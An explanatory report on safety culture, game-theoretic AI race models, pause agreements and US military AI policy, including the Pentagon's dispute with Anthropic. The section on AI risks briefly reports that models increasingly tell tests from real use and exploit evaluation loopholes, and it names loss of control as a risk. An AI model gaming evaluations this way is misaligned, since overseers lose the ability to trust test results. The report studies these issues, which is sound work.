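# Safety culture and competitive pressure in state-directed AI programmes

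## Background: safety culture, state direction and acceptable risk

A government that pays for a new technology may learn, close to a deadline, that a safety check needs more time than the plan allows. If it also believes a rival country could develop the technology first, it has to choose between finishing the check and meeting the deadline. It is hard to weigh a delay that is certain and visible to everyone against an accident that may never happen. The rival may also be further behind than the government thinks.

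This choice arises in state-directed programmes, meaning technology work whose goals or pace a government sets as owner, customer or planner, even if private firms carry it out. Officials and engineers face it now in artificial intelligence (AI) programmes in the United States, China and Britain, and faced it earlier with Soviet reactors, American spacecraft and submarines, and Chinese railways and airlines. Competitive pressure, the incentive to move faster because a rival may arrive first, is only part of the explanation, since a programme with no rival can still be under schedule pressure, the internal push to meet a launch date or an output target.

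### Where the term "safety culture" comes from

Whether an organisation gives way to such pressure depends partly on its safety culture. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in 1986 in its summary of the review meeting on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The group expanded on the idea in 1988 and devoted a report to it in 1991 (IAEA, 1998).

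The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), often cited as INSAG-4, opens with a definition because many people were already using the term without an agreed meaning. In paraphrase, an organisation and its staff have a safety culture when their habits and attitudes ensure that nuclear safety comes before other concerns and that each safety issue gets the attention its importance deserves.

INSAG divided safety culture into a framework, which managers must provide, and the response of the staff who work within it. The framework includes a written policy that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary, enough experienced people to do the work without undue haste, and rewards that do not depend on output alone. INSAG wanted staff to have a questioning attitude, work carefully without taking shortcuts, and communicate openly.

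The term "safety culture" can describe something an organisation ought to have. In a wider sense, it means the attitudes and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. Every organisation has a safety culture in this wider sense, though it may be a poor one.

### Why it is hard to measure

INSAG recognised that attitudes are intangible, and it expected organisations to answer any list of good practices with "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for visible signs of attitudes and ended the report with pages of questions for self-examination, which it did not intend as a yes/no checklist. Several concern the schedule. When a safety problem delays a plant's start-up, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first? How often may production needs interfere with planned training? Are shift supervisors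 interested in the problems, or solely in the schedules?

Later practice has added methods for assessing safety culture, but *Beyond Compliance*, a booklet from the US National Academies on offshore oil and gas, concludes that there is no agreed best one and recommends combining several. Surveys are cheap and allow comparisons between sites, but respondents can read the same question differently, and staff who distrust their managers may not answer candidly. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found differences between questionnaire and interview data at Norway's national rail administration and suggested that questionnaires alone are insufficient.

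According to *Beyond Compliance*, the more senior people are, the more favourably they view their organisation's safety culture, because bad news does not readily travel upward. This is a serious problem in a state-directed programme, where the minister or senior official who sets the deadline sits above the whole hierarchy.

Measurement also matters for law. Norway's petroleum regulations require companies to have a sound health, safety and environment culture. *Regulating the Intangible*, a study of that requirement, notes that informal working habits often matter for safety but are hard to specify, so formal systems of accountability tend to miss them. An inspector can check whether a valve meets a standard, but it is much less clear what the inspector should demand of a company whose culture is not the "right" one.

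Outside assessment of safety culture has barely begun in AI. The IAEA sends people to nuclear facilities to review documents and procedures, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, reports calls for audits of AI developers' safety culture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such organisational audits as still uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave eight of twelve AI companies 10% or less for risk culture, but it graded their written safety frameworks, which may make a company look more or less careful than it is.

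### The state as owner, customer, planner and regulator

A government can influence a risky technology in four roles, and it often holds several of them at once.

- As owner, it runs the facility and answers for what happens there. INSAG placed formal responsibility for a plant's safety on the organisation that operates it, so where the state is the operator, this responsibility falls on the state.
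- As customer, it buys from firms and controls the specification, the delivery date and the payment. INSAG expected operators to satisfy themselves, through third parties if necessary, that their suppliers were doing their part for safety. A government in a hurry can relax this check without changing any law.
- As planner, it sets national targets and rewards the managers and officials who meet them. INSAG's warning against incentives based on output alone applies directly here.
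- As regulator, it writes the safety rules, inspects the work, and grants or refuses permission to proceed.

The most difficult arrangement is a single body that both promotes and regulates a technology. Its head must report progress and also decide when to stop it, so a refusal on safety grounds counts as a failure to promote the technology. The incentives also favour going ahead, because a delay goes on the record but nobody can point to the accident it prevented.

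For this reason the IAEA report of 1991 asks governments to minimise conflicts of interest in safety matters and to protect regulators from pressure by bodies with less direct responsibility for safety. Making the regulator a separate agency is not enough. INSAG's questions for governments include whether the regulator's budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry, and whether anyone has interfered unduly in technical matters. The IAEA itself both issues safety standards and promotes atomic energy, since its principal objective is to enlarge atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. But it leaves reactor licensing to national authorities.

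Even an independent regulator depends on what developers disclose. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what past disasters can teach AI developers, gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft, but the system differed in the airliner in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. The paper attributes this to business pressure and observes that organisations often see safety work as adding cost and delaying projects.

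Regulators can also cause needless delay. INSAG wanted to know how much production a country had lost through unclear requirements or late decisions, and it warned regulators against stifling innovation by insisting on past methods.

### Risk tolerance and risk thresholds

Even an organisation with a strong safety culture must decide how large a risk justifies a delay. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, was one of the first to study this question analytically. In discussing his work, Khlaaf and West (2025) define two terms in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Risk tolerance is how much risk a society, government, organisation or individual is willing to bear. A risk threshold is the stated level of risk above which someone must act, and below which the risk may be acceptable. Risk tolerance is a matter of values, and a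 threshold expresses it as a figure against which engineers can check a design.

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper bound of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year (10⁻⁴), roughly the risk people normally accept in routine living, and a far stricter design target of 1 death per 100 million people a year (10⁻⁸). He wanted the gap because engineers can only estimate a reactor's risk, through a probabilistic analysis of its design, and the estimate may be wrong. If a design meets the target on paper but turns out to be a thousand times more dangerous, the true risk is 10⁻⁵, still a tenth of the upper bound. Because the danger falls mainly on the plant's neighbours, Starr also proposed that they receive compensating benefits, paid for as part of the plant's operating costs.

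Experts did not agree on these figures. Solomon and Nelson (1982) compared about 90 proposed criteria in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Many criteria differed by orders of magnitude, though the arguments for them were equally plausible. Limits on core melts ranged from about one in 2 million years of reactor operation to about one in 220, so the reactors then in service met some criteria and failed others. For the risk of death to an individual at or near the site, Starr's two figures were the highest and lowest proposed. Solomon and Nelson thought that a gap as wide as 10,000-fold might mask any benefit of having a numerical criterion. The objection is reasonable, because a regulator whose reactor falls between the two limits gets little guidance from them.

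The figures are also for a technology with a fixed location. If 50,000 people live near a plant and all face the upper-bound risk, the bound allows an average of five deaths a year. The same rate across a country of 300 million people would allow 30,000. A threshold for an AI system used throughout a country would therefore need to limit the total harm as well as the risk to each person.

Starr distinguished between individual and societal risk. Khlaaf and West explain that a society that values the individual considers it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, whereas a purely aggregate calculation treats the two as equal. Starr held that autocratic governments and military organisations lean towards the societal scale to preserve the regime, while democratic governments use a mix of both. A democracy may therefore treat risk more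 like an autocracy in its military programmes than in its civilian ones.

He also held that in a democracy the technologist's task is only to quantify the risk, and that society's decision-makers choose how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West found in 2025 that governments had not agreed on how much AI risk to accept, and they argue that, in the absence of agreement, developers have set weaker thresholds for defence.

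### The AI risks at stake

The most familiar danger is unreliability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists invented information, faulty code and misleading advice, and judges that current techniques do not reduce failure rates enough for many high-stakes settings. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line, raise the risk because people have less opportunity to intervene. A system can also cause harm while working as designed. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

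Misuse means that people use a working system to do harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage in which the AI company xAI acknowledges that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier for bad actors to get started. When the risk is misuse, the rushed decision is often about who gets access at release and which safeguards are in place.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. That judgement predates the AI agent incidents of mid-2026. The report also found that models more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. This weakens test and evaluation, the checks that a system works as required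 and fails safely. More time for testing may therefore provide less assurance for an AI system than for a reactor or a submarine.

Researchers disagree about how much attention this last risk deserves. Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical future systems because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real organisations. Their organisational evidence is relevant whichever risk one puts first, but a numerical threshold is easier to apply to failures that people can count. Solomon and Nelson found that none of the criteria for reactors dealt adequately with uncertain data, and there is far less data on loss of control.

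### Four questions for reading the cases

Kroll and colleagues reviewed disasters in several industries and concluded that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand and that social, political and economic factors kept organisations from acting on them. Explaining an accident therefore requires asking who could have acted on the knowledge and what they stood to lose by doing so. Four questions help to compare state-directed programmes.

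1. Who sets the pace? This may be a minister, a military customer, a planning body or a company's management. It matters whether that person also answers for accidents, and whether the date can move when a check fails.

2. Who holds stop authority, the power to halt work or refuse approval on safety grounds? A right to advise is weaker than a right to refuse. Even a right to refuse is worth little if its holder reports to the person who set the date.

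3. Does bad news reach the person with stop authority? Kroll and colleagues list "no bad news" cultures and permanent rush work among the preconditions of disaster. INSAG asked whether junior staff could take a concern directly to the plant manager, and whether managers rewarded those who did.

4. Who outside the programme can make unsafe work costly? An outside review alone may not do so: INSAG encouraged plants to consider requesting one, which leaves the initiative with the plant. A foreign government, a lender or a major buyer has more leverage if it can use conditionality, that is, make aid, membership or market access depend on a safety measure. Courts, insurers and legislatures may have leverage too, provided that they can find out what happened and the programme cannot simply do without them.

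## What race models and an experiment say about cutting safety

A programme under competitive pressure may cut safety even when everyone in it understands the danger. Game theory is one way to work out when this happens. A modeller writes down what each competitor can do and what each outcome is worth to it, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Because the numbers in such a model are assumptions, a government cannot use it to measure how dangerous a real race is, but can use it to identify which conditions push competitors towards less safety and which well-meant policies might backfire.

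### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report later published in the journal *AI & Society* (2016), models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later authors have extended the model to states. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

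A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the top team leads the second by Δ, the leader wants its safety level, s, to be as high as possible without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

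1. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap in capability by taking more risk.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the second team.
3. Standing back is worth s(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team then gets 1 − e.
4. The second team stands back if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

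The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because standing back is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the leader cuts its safety to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%, although neither team's capability has changed.

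Only the second team's enmity appears in this inequality, so a leader that hardly cares who wins may still have to cut safety because its rival cares a great deal. The leader can reduce the danger by making its victory less threatening to its rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects.

The size of the lead also affects safety. At e = 0.4, a team with a lead of 0.04 chooses a safety level of s = 0.1, while a lead of 0.4 allows total safety. With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. When e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

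Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know less. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. They then have to choose one safety level for every situation, whereas informed teams can cut safety sharply when they are weak or the race is close. But if teams already know their own strength, telling them their rivals' strength too can reduce the risk, as it does here when enmity is 0.5.

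### Luck, secrecy and states that fall behind

In that model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when m = 1 and 98% of the time when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the probability that the state with the higher score wins approaches 1, as in the earlier model.

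Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that the outcome depends less on luck. In a highly decisive race, a small cut in safety greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. When luck dominates, the same cut improves it very little.

Whether states should reveal their capabilities also depends on how decisive the race is. Disclosure can reduce competition if states learn that they are far apart, but it can also lead them to cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge of capabilities is generally safer than private knowledge. A government deciding whether to publish its progress would need to judge how much a small lead is worth, which is hard for a technology that nobody has built.

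Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the Manhattan Project's choice of speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests because he feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

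Race models can also include a losing state whose own programme can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then a public good, because each state's precautions slow its own programme while the other state shares the benefit.

A state that is behind may respond by taking more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied the effect of a capability gap over time in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In the formula s = Δ/e, by contrast, a wider lead always makes the leader safer. Enmity may matter in this way because a state far behind has little to lose by taking risks if its rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, but lets the leader go ahead if that victory would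 be tolerable.

In the same model, safety work and research progress are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more worthwhile. This can lead to risk compensation, where people respond to a safer technology by going faster and so lose part of the benefit.

### An experiment with paired volunteers

The players in these models calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, using volunteers recruited online. Its main analysis covers 338 participants, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

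Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and neither player knew when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

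A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers preregistered two questions, meaning they published them before collecting data. The first was whether people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They did not, choosing Unsafe 56% of the time on average in both groups. The second was whether people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate lottery task, would predict their choices in the race. It did not significantly predict them.

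The payoffs help to explain the first result. If two players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each ends up with 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 points in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group. A gain that large could tempt even a cautious person.

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in regressions that control for participants' backgrounds. About 69% of participants in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

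The other findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not set out to test. The clearest is that people tended to copy their opponent. In the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for differences between pairs, the ratio was only about 1.3 and not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

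The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the estimate is statistically significant only if the regression includes each player's first choice (p = 0.048). Without that variable p is 0.113, and in the preregistered type of regression it is 0.064. The estimate also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to the opposite result, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

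Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. It is even weaker evidence about states. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident in a state-directed programme harms people who had no say in it. Participants also knew the exact odds, played for a few pounds and had no colleague or regulator to object. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that participants copied an opponent's risky move, because experiments on other repeated games have found similar tit-for-tat behaviour. Historical evidence is needed to show whether ministries behave this way.

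### Three labs and a common rule on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how long a race between three AI companies would take. The race covers a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A faster company has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but speed leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the stakes of all three.

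The model's central quantity is the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the accumulated risk. A company keeps slowing down until this value falls to what it would lose from another month's delay.

- Under a common rule that binds all three, the only cost is waiting longer for the profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. Nobody gains or loses ground.
- A racing company counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, so waiting has to bring three times the benefit, or 0.75%. It also loses ground to its rivals, which adds 7.5%. It therefore refuses to slow down unless a month is worth about 8.3%.

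| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are scenario inputs, not estimates. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development. Gan set the strength of the competition to make racing companies take 18 months, so of the two durations, only the 69 months is a result of the model. The common rule is also close to a halt, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research.

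If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The gap in risk has two causes, competition for the prize and each company's neglect of the risk it imposes on the others. Averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed, competition accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case but 44% in the 25% case.

Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the 0.06% level, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule.

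The model also shows risk compensation. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they respond by spending more on capability research, and the risk falls only to 66%. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk to 54%, even though the companies race faster than before. Combining that requirement with a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%.

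Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each company remains free to choose its speed. It can lower the risk only by increasing safety work or making it more effective. This conclusion depends on how the model represents audits and is not evidence of how the accord works in practice. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor's findings could lead a company to stop training an AI system, in which case the accord would also affect speed.

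In the model, complete openness works as well as a common rule. If all the companies published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. In reality, companies publish late and keep some work private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

### A pause between two countries

A rule that binds only domestic companies leaves them exposed to foreign rivals. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a country following the 0.06% rule would lose its lead after about 14 months to a rival that started six months behind. One domestic ceiling on monthly risk makes the leading country's own programme safer but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the unrestrained rival can draw level.

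If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but each may be tempted to continue in secret. In the model, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can close the same gap faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time there is to detect cheating and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

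Gan calls cooperation supportable if both countries would agree to pay for monitoring and neither would gain by cheating. In the baseline example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0.

1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, because the average payoff is then 2.5.
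2. Inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m a month. To reach 32% within w months, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter response time requires more monitoring.
3. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and monitoring costs it 27 × m. It will therefore accept m only up to 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement holds because cheating brings no gain on average, which may not reassure a government that fears a single successful breach.

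These inputs are also illustrative, not estimates. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A rival six months behind but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it would be possible at the baseline monitoring cost.

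The baseline game also uses lower catastrophe risks than the scenario behind the model. With the scenario's risks, an open race is so dangerous that at first neither side would believe the other's threat to restart. The two sides can sustain cooperation only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, once safety research during the pause has made a race less deadly.

The direction of the result is more useful than the exact date. If computing power grows during a pause, monitoring has to become cheaper or more intensive to remain as strong a deterrent. The model implies that an agreement which also froze computing power would remove this time limit, though inspectors would have to verify the freeze as well. Committing both countries to the same safety research makes the pause more valuable to them, which in the example delays the date to month 25.5.

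### Can a state be a single player?

The models of international races treat each country as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Ministries, military customers, companies and regulators share the decisions in real programmes, and they want different things.

The people who decide may not suffer the full harm of a disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the officials who run the second team would keep their careers after a disaster, they might value it at 0.5 instead of 0. The same reasoning then gives s = 0.5 × Δ/e. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, as it would if enmity doubled. This effect would not appear in a model with one payoff for the whole country, because the country's losses from a disaster have not changed.

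Companies within a country may also race each other. In one of Gan's papers companies choose the pace, while in the other a government can halt all domestic research at once. To keep its side of a pause, a government would first have to impose on its companies a rule that each has a commercial reason to resist.

A state may not be trying to win an AI race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but they find that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 a US congressional advisory commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches human experts across most tasks. A model that assumes both countries are determined to win will tend to predict a race, and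 a government that acts on that prediction could provoke one.

Even a government that wants to win may not know whether it is ahead or how much winning would matter. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so two countries can disagree about which of them is ahead. Some analysts expect superintelligence to overturn nuclear deterrence, while others think that countermeasures or espionage would limit any advantage. The first group would set e close to 1 and the second much lower, and both may work for the same government. A race could also lead to war, which these models leave out.

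The single-actor assumption is more reasonable in wartime, when a government can impose one aim on its ministries and contractors, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. It is least convincing where a regulator has stop authority, because the people racing cannot choose their own safety level. If a regulator kept the second team's safety at 0.8 or above, a leader with Δ = 0.2 could choose total safety however great the enmity, since the second team could no longer overtake by taking more risk. Countries have no common regulator, so the leader would have to trust the rival's regulator to refuse approval.

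A disaster also ends the game in all of these models, so nobody investigates it, dismisses the people responsible or changes the rules before trying again. The models therefore cannot explain why one programme becomes safer after an accident while another carries on as before.

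## The United States: military AI and the Genesis Mission

In the American military AI programme, the president and the defence secretary decide how fast the work moves, private companies build the most advanced models, and commanders are responsible for how their units use them. The government funds the work and writes most of the safety rules. Since January 2025 it has changed many of those rules to speed up adoption, citing competition with foreign rivals as a reason.

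### The rules before 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It allows such weapons but requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review and approve most new types before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

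In 2020 the department also adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant that people could detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that showed it. President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, also called for faster adoption, but its accompanying framework prohibited some uses and required agencies to assess and test the riskier ones.

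Donald Trump's Executive Order 14179, of January 2025, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI. Because dominance is relative, a programme that aims for it has no fixed level of capability at which it can slow down, and has to speed up whenever a rival does.

### The January 2026 memo

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned this goal into working rules on 9 January 2026. In a memo to senior leaders of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department, he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system does what people want. Hegseth did not quantify either risk, so officials cannot tell from the memo how unreliable a model may be before it is unfit for use.

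The memo works through deadlines, measurements, money and waivers.

1. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. This is a primary criterion for future purchases.
2. Seven "pace-setting projects" each have a single accountable leader and had six months to give a first demonstration to users. They range from new ways of fighting with AI to agents that support battle management. Their leaders show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, with a focus on deployment speed and cycle time.
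3. The CDAO ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.
4. Officials must remove "blockers", a list in which Hegseth includes test and evaluation and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

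The figures the deputy secretary receives each month measure how fast a project is moving. The unclassified memo includes no measure of errors, near misses or harm, although officials could count failures when they define a system's effect on the mission. A project leader under these rules has more to gain from releasing a system early than from finding a fault. INSAG, the nuclear safety group, had warned against rewarding output alone.

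The 30-day target does not oblige the department to field every new model. But the 30 days start on the day of public release, regardless of the model's purpose or how much it differs from the previous one. A developer may have tested the model for months by then, though probably not on military tasks or with classified data. A supplier that wanted more time for those tests would do worse on one of the main purchasing criteria.

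The under secretary for research and engineering runs the Barrier Removal Board and also receives the monthly reports on speed. The official responsible for speed can therefore waive checks that slow work down, although safety engineers usually keep these roles separate. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, not a statute, and Hegseth did not specify whether the board may waive the directive's testing requirements or whether the directive's own waiver procedure still applies.

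Hegseth explained his thinking in a speech at SpaceX that month. He said the department would treat barriers such as test and evaluation as operational risks, as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. The definition drops the principle of equity, which he attacked by name, and has no equivalent of the requirement that people be able to switch off a misbehaving system.

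Some of the barriers should be removed. Military software needs a security approval called an authorization to operate, and Hegseth wants each part of the department to accept approvals that another part has already granted. This saves time without removing a check. But the same board can remove either a duplicate form or a necessary test, and outsiders would need a list of its waivers to tell which it had removed.

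### A smaller test office

The board cannot waive testing that Congress requires by law. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees much of that testing. Congress created the office in 1983 to assess independently whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports to the defence secretary and to Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior executive. He argued that it had taken on redundant work that the law did not require and that this slowed the delivery of weapons.

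The armed services have their own test organisations and carry out most trials, so the cut did not halve the amount of testing. The office approves their plans for major programmes and reports on the results. With half the staff, it has less capacity to question a service that wants favourable results. AI increases the workload because a supplier may replace a model several times a year, and a test of one version is only partial evidence about the next.

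### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also refuse to allow uses of its product that it considers unsafe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

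Hegseth's January memo made a conflict with Anthropic likely. He wanted models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and he gave the department 180 days to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused to give up its two limits, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

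Negotiations failed after several months. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the move as unprecedented. Hegseth used two different laws to make the designation and ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, while Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

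Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations rested on two laws, and it got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

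Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, quotes their view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

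The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Press Rundown reports that the panel delayed the effect of its decision and that Anthropic was considering asking the full appeals court to review it.

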